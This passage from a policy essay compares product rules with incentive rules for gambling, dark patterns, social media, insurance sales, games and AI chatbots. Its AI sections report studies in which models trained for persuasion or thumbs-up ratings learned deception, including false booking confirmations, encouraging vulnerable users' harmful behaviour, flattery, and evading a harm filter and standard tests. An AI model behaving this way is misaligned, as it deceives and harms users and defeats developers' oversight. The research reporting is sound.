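Louise Sharpe and colleagues (2005) tested eight experimental gambling machines in Australian clubs and hotels, covering every combination of three changes: a maximum bet of $1, slower reels and no slot for large banknotes. They watched 779 people play. Players on the machines with the $1 limit lost less, placed fewer bets, played for less time, and drank and smoked less. Sharpe and colleagues concluded that, of the three changes, only the bet limit was likely to help problem gamblers.

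The evidence on speed is weaker. Robert Ladouceur and Serge Sévigny (2006) randomly assigned 43 occasional gamblers to video lottery machines that took either 5 or 15 seconds per game. People on the fast machines played more games and underestimated the number by more, but they did not lose control of their time or money any more often. A study this small, with only occasional gamblers, could easily miss an effect on people with a gambling problem. Philip Newall and colleagues (2022) later found that limiting the speed of play in an online roulette game reduced the amount people gambled.

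These findings give some support to stake limits like the British £2 cap. But Sharpe and colleagues recorded play at the experimental machines, and a gambler who loses less at one machine can move to another. A national limit leaves no uncapped machines of the same type to move to, but gamblers can still switch to online casinos unless the limit covers those too.

### Dark patterns and the missing backlash

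Experiments have tested the dark patterns that the European Commission wants to ban. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tried several on samples of American adults that matched the census. Participants answered questions about privacy for ten minutes. The researchers then told them on screen that they had a heightened concern about privacy and had been signed up for a data protection plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, though nobody paid.

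One group simply chose whether to accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not wish to protect their data. A third group saw the same screens followed by several more, with countdown timers that delayed anyone trying to refuse.

In a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reported acceptance rates of 11% without dark patterns, 26% with mild ones and 42% with aggressive ones. Counting people who left the survey partway through the screens as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%.

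Customers reacted badly only to the aggressive version. About 13% of that group expressed anger, compared with 6% in each of the others, and 11% quit, compared with 1.5% of those who saw the mild patterns. Mood in the mild group was about the same as in the group that saw no patterns. A company that used the mild patterns would have more than doubled its sign-ups without annoying its customers. Its competitors could do the same, which is the situation that supporters of product rules describe. A rule against only the most aggressive tricks would leave the more profitable mild ones in place.

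A second experiment with 3,777 people tested the patterns separately and also varied the price of the plan. At $8.99 a month, 19.8% accepted, and at $38.99 a month, 17.3% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A tax may therefore do little to discourage such sales, because a company could apparently pass a large tax on to its customers and lose few of them at sign-up. However, the plan began with a free month, so participants may have expected to cancel before paying, and 21% said they definitely would.

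The second experiment asked some people whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes, and half of that third did not realise they had accepted. Less educated people were more susceptible. Dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

Strahilevitz favours a symmetry rule. A company that asks customers who refuse whether they are sure must also ask customers who accept, and cancelling must be as easy as joining. This is a product rule, but it is broad enough to cover future tricks that make one choice harder than the other, so companies would find it harder to evade than a list of ten banned designs. It would not help with features such as autoplay, where there may be no second option to compare.

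In a field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw on real websites. Obstruction, which hid the options behind an extra click, was the most effective dark pattern, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without any dark patterns. Banning dark patterns in cookie banners would therefore leave most of the tracking in place, which gives people who worry about targeted advertising a reason to want rules on the tracking itself.

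### Paying people to use social media less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most informative experiment on social media. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and measured the time each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments, and some people got both.

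One treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. Using social media less for a while made people want it less later, which economists call habit formation.

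The other treatment gave people an app for setting daily limits on each of their other apps. Using it was optional, but the researchers guided people through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% of the group set binding limits and kept using them to the end. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the app for three weeks. People who simply enjoyed their time on social media would have no reason to pay for a way to restrict it.

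Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction that the limits achieved because the model includes the long-run effect of habit. The experiment did not remove any feature from any app, so neither figure estimates what a ban on addictive design would do. The 31% is better read as a rough ceiling for what design rules could achieve among people like these, on the apps of 2020, because some people would struggle to put down even a plain app.

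The payments in this experiment went to users, so it did not test a rule that changes platforms' incentives. The payments worked like a price on users' time, which platforms do not charge. A tax on a platform's revenue would not create such a price unless the platform began to charge by the hour. The strong response to $2.50 shows how much users would cut back if their time on a platform cost them money, but not whether a platform that earned less from their time would try less hard to keep them using it.

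In a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, the same three economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) suggest that governments could require platforms to prompt users to set limits, or to switch on default limits that users can change. The design of the limit matters. In the experiment, some people could override a limit at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not override it at all. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time, let people override limits immediately. The brief also mentions bans on particular features and liability for deliberately addictive design, so it covers both rules on products and changes to incentives.

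They are cautious about reducing everyone's use because they estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while a single large platform gives its users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Self-control problems also vary widely, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Cutting use did little for people's mood, at least over a few weeks. The payments improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that came mainly from better concentration, and the limits had no statistically significant effect on it.

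The experiment treated individuals while their friends carried on as usual. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others suggesting that many people use social media partly because everyone else does, and would be better off if everyone left. If that is right, a rule that reduced everyone's use at once could do more good than the experiment implies, because nobody would miss out.

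### Switching off autoplay and ranked feeds

Brennan Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested a product rule more directly by turning off autoplay on Netflix. In their experiment with 76 American users, people watched less each day and had shorter sessions when autoplay was off. Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions, so such features are not limited to platforms funded by advertising. This is a problem for the theory that a tax on digital advertising would make media companies stop trying to hold people's attention.

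Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta on a much larger experiment around the 2020 US election. For three months they replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Those who lost the ranked feed on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A law that switched off ranked feeds on every platform would prevent users from moving to a ranked feed elsewhere, so the experiment probably understates how much such a law would reduce total use. It may also overstate the reduction, because companies would have years to make their chronological feeds more compelling.

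Most other recent trials add an interruption instead of removing the feature. *Can't Stop* (2026) reports a seven-day study in which 104 people who scroll through short videos each received three kinds of interruption. The visual and vibrating ones grew stronger until they reached full strength after three and a half minutes. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports a randomised experiment with 269 Danes aged 13 to 17 that added a decision point when they opened an app. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) used a randomised field experiment to examine whether people kept using an app after a limit they had set for themselves. These trials test what a phone maker could add on top of an app, not what would happen if the app itself had to change. A platform that benefits from longer sessions would also have reason to make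 its own interruptions easy to dismiss.

Shorter sessions do not prove that people are better off. Viewers may watch less without autoplay because it tempted them to watch more than they wanted, or because finding the next episode has become a nuisance. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people planning ahead would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if they would keep it. Few of the trials apply this test, though a court or regulator that wants to ban addictive features would need it.

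*Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a change to the part of the product that makes money. The researchers gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that either hid nearly all the ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%. Users barely notice the ads, so a platform can show many of them without losing much of its audience, whereas people are much more sensitive to a price in money. The experiment barely changed Facebook's incentives, because the revenue from 1,810 people is trivial to the company. But it suggests that a cap on the number of ads would not reduce use by itself, and might slightly increase it, unless the platform responded to the lost revenue by competing less hard for attention.

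### Insurance agents who live on commission

Economists have studied sellers' rewards by sending trained people to pose as customers, a method known as an audit study. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) used it on life insurance agents in India. The pretend customers asked agents for a recommendation, and the researchers varied what they said about their needs and beliefs.

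The agents overwhelmingly recommended products that paid them high commissions and were worse for the customer in every respect than another available option. The usual example is whole life insurance, which combines insurance with savings. A customer can generally get the same cover and more savings by buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a bank. IFMR LEAD (2011), an Indian research centre, reported that in the first 299 visits agents pushed unit-linked plans, which tie a life policy to investments and paid much higher commissions. The trade website Cafemutual reported in *Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013) that 9% of agents gave suitable advice.

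Agents also usually agreed when an uninformed customer believed that an unsuitable product was right. The study's published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), adds that agents seemed to care more about how much customers would pay than about how much insurance they needed. Commissions give agents a reason to flatter customers who are about to buy the wrong product, much as training on thumbs-up ratings rewards a chatbot for flattery.

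The audits cannot prove that commissions caused the bad advice, because the researchers could not randomly assign agents to different pay. Some agents may have believed that the products were good, perhaps because the insurance companies trained them to. But a change in regulation offered another way to test the effect of commissions. From 1 July 2010, the Indian insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on equity-linked policies (Plausibly Exogenous, *Insurance Agents*, 2025), but not on other policies.

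The agents' pay still depended on commissions, so they responded to the rule by recommending other high-commission products that did not require disclosure. This substitution by sellers is the most direct evidence so far for the claim that firms under the same incentive will find the next harmful product. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because the regulator chose the date and the rule applied to every agent at once. Anything else that changed in the Indian market around July 2010 could have contributed.

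Supporters of product rules could reply that the mistake was to cover only one kind of policy, and that agents would have had nothing to switch to if the rule had covered every policy. They could also cite Cafemutual's report that agents gave better advice when they faced competition. The report's headline also credits disclosure with an improvement, which is more favorable than the researchers' own summary.

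Disclosure can even make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in a laboratory game. One person guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance, and an adviser who had looked more closely suggested a figure. The researchers paid some advisers more if the guess was accurate and others more if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the guesser knew about the conflict of interest, advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

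This is one of the few experiments that randomly assigned a human adviser's reward, and the reward alone raised the figure advisers suggested by a quarter. The game was played for small stakes between strangers who would never meet again. The effect could be weaker among insurance agents, who have reputations to protect, or stronger, because they depend on the income.

### AI models trained to win customers

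AI models allow a cleaner experiment, because developers improve them by rewarding some answers over others, and a researcher can choose what to reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, one each from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, to compete for audiences. Each model wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates or social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. The two models then learned from the versions that most of the audience preferred. In one method, text feedback, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

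Training made the models more persuasive. Llama trained with text feedback beat the untrained version in about 56% of sales contests. Human judges also preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the texts for deceptive or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

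| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

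Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. The changes are mostly modest. El and Zou report that misrepresentation by Llama rose 14%, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. That difference is smaller than the variation between the checker's runs on the untrained model, when it flagged 1.76% of pitches in one run and 2.54% in the other two. The rise in Qwen's disinformation is much more convincing, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, with nearly identical results each time.

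The headline figures in El and Zou's summary also need careful reading, because some of them combine results from different training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from one method and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. The election figures also mix models and methods, but the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

When El and Zou replaced the simulated audience's biographies with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly, so the effect depends on the audience. The comparison also lacks a control group given the same amount of training with a neutral reward, so the extra training itself could explain part of the change. However, texts usually became more harmful as models became more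 persuasive, which suggests that the reward caused at least part of the increase.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a reward closer to a chatbot company's own interests. They trained a version of Llama on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

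In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. They gave bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to give false confirmations. In another set, users talked about problems such as drug use and gave good ratings when the model supported what they wanted to do, so it learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme, and to leave out the risks when a user was considering something harmful, such as smoking for the first time.

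Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore gave only some users traits that made them vulnerable, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour. It gave everyone else sensible advice, so a company that looked at its average user would see nothing wrong.

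The experiment by Williams and colleagues assumes that some users reward harmful answers, so it cannot show how common such users are, but it does show that a model will learn through training to find and exploit them if they exist. All the users were simulated, partly because it would be unethical to try this on people in distress. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human approval made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Their own models were small by today's standards, though versions of Google's Gemma with up to 27 billion parameters learned the same habits.

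Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues (2025) found that companion chatbots often answer a goodbye with guilt or a hint that the user will miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* that companies may not know about each manipulative tactic but do know that their models learn to keep people on the app. A developer can therefore end up with a dark pattern that nobody designed, which makes it hard for a regulator to list such patterns in advance.

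### Do instructions and filters help?

The easiest safeguard is to instruct the model to behave well. El and Zou told their models to be truthful and stick to the facts, but harmful content still increased. They did not train a comparison model without these instructions, so the instructions may have prevented some deception, but they did not prevent all of it.

Williams and colleagues tried two stronger remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, and none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the conversations about drug use and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that got through.

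In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter did not flag this as harmful, so the model could still avoid bad ratings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis predicts this result, and the Indian insurance agents responded in the same way. In both cases the reward stayed the same, and the rule covered only some of the ways to earn it.

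These results support the incentive side's diagnosis, but they do not settle which remedy a government should choose. The reward in these experiments is a training signal, which a company's profit motive affects only indirectly, through the developers who choose it. A legislature could tax the revenue of chatbot companies and hope that they choose a different signal, or it could forbid them to train on user ratings. Such a ban would be a fairly strict product rule, since training on ratings also makes models more useful. El and Zou encountered a milder restriction when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI blocked the job because it involved elections, but it had no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement, and anyone can train an open model without permission.

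A regulator would also have trouble finding the harm from outside. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the models often scored no worse than before training. Those with extra safety training scored better, although they still encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. The tests did not include conversations like the ones in which the models had learned to manipulate people, and only the developer has those. To detect the manipulation, an outside inspector would have to know how to write like the vulnerable 2% of users.

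## Before-and-after studies of product rules: gambling, video games and social media

A law covers a whole market, so its results include the responses that experiments leave out. Researchers usually study a law by comparing figures from before and after it took effect, but the economy, the season and other laws change at the same time. They can better separate out the law's effect if they also have figures for a similar group that it does not cover, since other changes should have affected that group too.

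If harm hardly falls after a product rule takes effect, companies may have ignored the rule, customers may have moved to a substitute, or the restricted feature may never have been the main source of harm. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and researchers cannot tell them apart from total revenue or total use alone.

### Betting terminals in Britain

In April 2015, four years before it cut the maximum stake on betting terminals to £2, the British government began requiring customers to log in to an account or get permission from counter staff before staking more than £50 on a single spin. The culture department's evaluation, published in January 2016, found that few customers did either. The amount staked in bets above £50 fell by about £6 billion, but the amount staked in bets of £40 to £50 rose by about £5 billion. If the same gamblers made both changes, roughly four-fifths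 of the money no longer staked above £50 had moved to bets of £40 to £50. Some gamblers may also have played for longer to make up for the smaller bets.

The £2 limit of April 2019 prevented that response, but customers could still switch to slot games on the same terminals. Slot games already had a £2 limit but allowed a spin every 2.5 seconds, while roulette and similar games, which had allowed £100 stakes, were limited to one spin every 20 seconds. The table shows the most a customer could stake in a minute and the average loss at that pace. The operator keeps 2.7% of roulette stakes in the long run, and the table assumes that it keeps 9% of slot stakes.

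| Game | Maximum stake | Most staked per minute | Average loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, before April 2019 | £100 | £300 | £8.11 |
| Roulette, since April 2019 | £2 | £6 | £0.16 |
| Slot games, before and after | £2 | £48 | £4.32 |

The cap made roulette almost harmless, but customers could switch to slots on the same screen and still lose money about half as fast as the heaviest roulette players had. The cap therefore cut the maximum rate of loss by nearly half, although it cut the maximum stake by 98%.

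Many customers did switch, and slot games soon produced most of the machines' income, but the terminals earned far less than before. Before the cut, their gross gambling yield (the money gamblers stake minus the winnings paid back to them) was about £1.8 billion a year. It fell by more than a third in the first year. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) puts the yield from machines in the largest chains at £276 million for January to March 2026, or about £1.1 billion a year. Prices have risen by roughly 30% since 2019, so the yield has fallen by more than half in real terms.

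Some of the decline came from shops closing. Britain had more than 8,000 betting shops when the cap took effect and now has fewer than 6,000. William Hill blamed the cap when it announced in July 2019 that it would close about 700. A closed shop stops causing harm, so supporters of the cap could count closures as part of its effect.

Within days, the bookmakers Paddy Power and Betfred tried to get around the rule by introducing roulette-like games that counted as ordinary bets, to which the £2 limit did not apply. They withdrew the games after the Gambling Commission warned them. Advocates of incentive rules can cite the companies' quick workaround as evidence, but the regulator also stopped it quickly, which supports the case for product rules. The regulator succeeded partly because the new games were on show in high-street shops.

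How much of the money went to online gambling is much less clear. Online slots grew after 2019, but they had been growing before, and national totals do not show whether individual gamblers moved from shops to phones. The pandemic closed the shops in March 2020, so there is less than a year of data in which the cap was the main change. The cap clearly reduced losses on the terminals. Its effect on gamblers' total losses is uncertain, although they probably did not lose all of that money elsewhere instead.

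The government is still adding to the rules. New machines will need time and loss limits from June 2027 and will not be allowed "turbo" features that speed up play (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). Existing machines are exempt, which gives operators a reason to keep them for as long as they can.

### Stake limits for online slots

In 2025, Britain limited stakes on online slot games to £5 a spin for all adults from 9 April, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. The first quarter of 2026 was the last that could be compared with a quarter before the limits. The table uses the Gambling Commission's figures, and some of the 2025 values and the last two rows are calculated from them.

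| Online slots, largest operators | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | £690 million | £773 million | +12% |
| Active accounts, monthly average | 4.5 million | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Spins | 23.4 billion | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Sessions | 172 million | 202 million | +18% |
| Yield per session | £4.01 | £3.82 | −5% |
| Sessions over an hour, as a share of all sessions | 5.9% | 4.4% | −1.5 points |
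| Yield per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p | +5% |
| Yield per account per month | £51 | £54 | +6% |

Operators earned more even though the average session became shorter, because an 18% rise in the number of sessions outweighed a 5% fall in the yield per session. If the session figures are right, gamblers were playing more often and losing less each time.

They may not be right, because some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, and the Commission warns that this affects the comparison. For example, if a man plays for 50 minutes, stops for 20 and then plays for another 30, a company that ends a session after half an hour without a spin would record one session of 100 minutes. If it changed the cut-off to ten minutes, it would record two sessions, each shorter than an hour. The number of sessions would rise, the yield per session would fall and a long session would disappear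 from the statistics, although the man had played no differently. The Commission does not say what the operators changed, so this example is hypothetical, but a change of that kind would produce the pattern in the table.

The figures in the last two rows of the table do not depend on how sessions are counted, and both rose. Inflation explains part of the increase, and the yield figures may include free bets and bonuses. Still, neither is evidence that the average customer lost less.

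The £5 limit was aimed at customers who stake more than average. If a slot game keeps about 5% of stakes, a loss of 3.1p per spin implies an average stake of around 60p, so the limit affects only the minority of spins that used to exceed £5. The total would not show whether people who used to bet £20 a spin now lose much less while millions of others lose slightly more. Operators rely heavily on a small group of big spenders, and the limit matters most for that group. A good test would compare how losses were spread across customers before and after the limit, but the published totals do not allow this.

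The 12% rise in yield doesn't show what the limit did either, because nobody knows how fast slots would have grown without it. InterGame, a trade publication, reported that yield was already growing by 16% a year in the quarter to September 2024, before any limit. If that had continued, yield in early 2026 would have been about £800 million, and the limit might have saved gamblers roughly £27 million in the quarter. It is also reasonable to assume that growth would have slowed to 8%, in which case yield would have been about £745 million and the limit would appear to have increased losses.

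In the same period, the government's review of gambling law also brought in checks on financially vulnerable customers and new rules on direct marketing. Gamblers may also have been moving from sports betting to slots. In the year to March 2026, online casino yield, which includes slots, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion while online betting fell 6.6%, according to Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026). A slots limit would not have caused such a shift, but the shift could hide the limit's effect.

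The different limit for young adults offers a better comparison. A 24-year-old can stake up to £2 and a 25-year-old up to £5, and the two are otherwise much alike. If losses among 24-year-olds fell more than losses among 25-year-olds after May 2025, the lower limit probably caused the difference. Operators have data on every customer's age and stakes, which could also show whether young people who reached the limit moved to other casino games, which the slots limit does not cover.

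The official evaluation may answer some of this. The National Centre for Social Research is conducting it for the Commission and the culture department, using interviews, surveys and data from several operators. In *Evaluation update*, Sutcliffe (2026) said in February that a report should appear by the end of the year but would not be the final word on the reforms. The Commission has stopped publishing the quarterly data in the table.

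Gamblers can also move to illegal sites, which set their own limits and report nothing to the Commission. In 2024, the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that 1.5 million people in Britain staked up to £4.3 billion a year on the black market. The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents the bookmakers, paid for the study. The estimate predates the limits, so it cannot show that they sent anyone to an illegal site. Rising yield at the licensed operators suggests that gamblers have not left in large numbers. But people who want to stake £50 a spin are the most likely to leave, and losing a few thousand of them would barely change the totals, even though they would account for a good deal of harm.

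### Limits on children's playing time in China

China has gone further than any other large country in limiting when and for how long people can use a product. From November 2019, game companies could let under-18s play for at most 90 minutes on an ordinary day, with no play between 10pm and 8am. From September 2021, under-18s could play only from 8pm to 9pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players have to register under their real names so companies can identify minors.

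Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its domestic games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Their share of spending fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. These figures identify minors by account registration, so they count a child who plays on a parent's account, or on one rented from a stranger, as an adult.

David Zendle and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by ignoring the ages listed on accounts. They obtained records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China, from tens of thousands of games and over 2 billion accounts, and checked whether heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, became less common after the 2019 rule. Heavy play on any given account became 1.14 times more likely in a given week. Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to treat only a doubling or halving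 as meaningful, so they reported no meaningful change. They reached the same conclusion in a further analysis of the 2021 rule.

Zendle and colleagues' result is good evidence that the rule did not greatly reduce heavy gaming in the population, but it cannot rule out a large effect on minors, the group the rule was written for, because the researchers could not tell which players were minors. If minors accounted for a tenth of all heavy play and the rule stopped every one of them, heavy play overall would fall by only 10%, well short of the halving the researchers had decided to look for.

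Both sources may be right. Tencent probably did stop most play on children's accounts, and an unknown number of those children probably carried on with an adult's account. Some may also have switched to short videos. ByteDance limited this option in September 2021 by allowing under-14s only 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but children could get around that limit with an adult's account too. A survey that asked children directly, including about borrowed accounts and other apps, would help, although they might be reluctant to admit breaking a government rule.

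The time limits do not change the games themselves. In December 2023 the Chinese regulator published draft design rules that would have banned games from rewarding players of any age for logging in daily or spending repeatedly. Shares in Tencent and its rival NetEase fell sharply the same day, and within weeks the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website. Limits on children cost Tencent very little, since children had brought in less than 5% of its game revenue. Rules on the features that made money from adults would have cost much more, and the Chinese government backed away from them despite its power over companies.

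### Loot boxes in Belgium

Players buy loot boxes without knowing which prizes they will get. In April 2018 Belgium's Gaming Commission declared that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law, which made them illegal without a licence. A company that kept selling them risked a fine of up to €800,000 and prison for its managers.

Some of the biggest companies complied. Electronic Arts stopped selling the in-game currency that Belgian players used to buy card packs in its FIFA football games, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games from the country. But Leon Xiao (2023) examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82 still sold random rewards. A year earlier, Xiao and two colleagues had found them in 77 of the top 100 in Britain, where they were legal.

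The census probably overstates how common loot boxes were across all games, because it covered the highest-earning games, and a game that gives up its loot boxes earns less and may drop off the list. A product rule is supposed to bind every seller, but Belgium's ban bound only the companies that chose to obey it. If those companies lose revenue and the ones that ignore the ban do not, money moves to the ones that ignore it.

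Xiao blames a lack of enforcement. The regulator had threatened prosecution, but four years later anyone with a phone could still find plenty of illegal products in the app store. Belgium is therefore a poor test of whether companies replace a banned feature with something similar, because most companies had no need to. It shows that the size of a penalty matters little when companies do not expect to pay it. For example, a 1% chance of an €800,000 fine costs a company €8,000 on average, which a successful game can earn in minutes.

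### Australia's age limit for social media

Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms in Australia, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The law does not specify how platforms should check a user's age, and it does not punish children or parents. It also does not require platforms to change their design.

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to the first official figure from eSafety, the regulator responsible for the law (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, 2026). Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates, unused or held by younger children. The count shows that the platforms acted, but not how many children stopped using them.

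eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better idea. It reports a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, first questioned just before the law took effect and again three to four months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, and about three in five children still used social media every day. Of the children who lost all their accounts, who made up 13% of the sample, more than three-quarters carried on using at least one restricted platform without an account of their own.

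The survey had no comparison group, because the law applied to every child in the sample. Children normally get more accounts as they grow older, so the share would probably have risen slightly without the law, and the survey may understate the law's effect.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 young people aged 12 to 16 and compared those just under 16 with those just over it. Little else changes on a sixteenth birthday, so a jump in social media use at that age would probably be due to the law. They found no clear jump. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −92 to +83 points, which includes almost every possible result. Only 87 participants were close enough to the threshold to be included. The researchers had planned the study to detect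 a difference of 45 points, far more than anyone could expect in three months.

Their simpler figures are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If daily use would otherwise have risen as much in the younger group as in the older one, the law reduced it by about 18 percentage points. But the older group had only 100 people, and the researchers recruited volunteers, partly through advertisements on social media. Part of the rise among the older teenagers could easily be chance, so the result is compatible with a useful reduction or with almost none.

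Weak enforcement explains much of the disappointment. In eSafety's survey, half of the children who still had an account said that at least one platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37%, the account gave their age as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN to make their phone appear to be in another country, and few needed to, because the platforms had barely tried to keep them out. In Barnes and colleagues' study, the most common age check only asked users how old they were.

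There are also early signs of substitution. The share of children using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Pinterest, which the law did not cover, grew from 16.6% of children to 21.8%. Reddit grew although the law covered it, perhaps because children were leaving stricter platforms. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly in the official survey, and in the other study more young people reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more. Whether this substitution is harmful depends on the replacement. Many parents would consider a group chat with school friends, which has no endless feed, an improvement.

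The law may also have been aimed at the wrong thing. It restricts accounts, but in the second survey 73.6% of the children had used YouTube in the previous four weeks and only 23.3% had their own account. Anyone can watch YouTube without logging in, and autoplay still works. The rule does address some risks, such as contact from strangers, because a child without an account cannot post or receive messages. It does much less about the features that keep people watching, which also remain in place for everyone over 16.

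Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, a worrying unintended effect. Parents who assume the law has dealt with the problem may supervise less.

The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media also fell, from 85.1% before the law to 74.0% afterwards, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If many children use social media mainly because their friends do, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, a small fall in use could lead to larger ones. Three months is too short to tell. eSafety plans to survey the children for two years, and Barnes and colleagues planned their next round for December 2026.

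The regulator reached much the same conclusion. In March 2026, eSafety (2026) said in its compliance update that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, though the courts would ultimately decide what counts as reasonable steps. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against all five, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). Days later Meta also faced a class action in Australia over harm to children, an incentive rule operating alongside the product rule.

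### What would make companies comply

Britain's age checks for pornography show that a rule about who may use a website can have a quick effect. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornographic sites fell by 30% to 50% after the checks began. VPN subscriptions also surged, so some users probably kept visiting the sites by connecting through another country, and others may have moved to sites that ignored the law. Even allowing for this, the fall seems much larger than the 4-point drop in children's use of restricted platforms in Australia.

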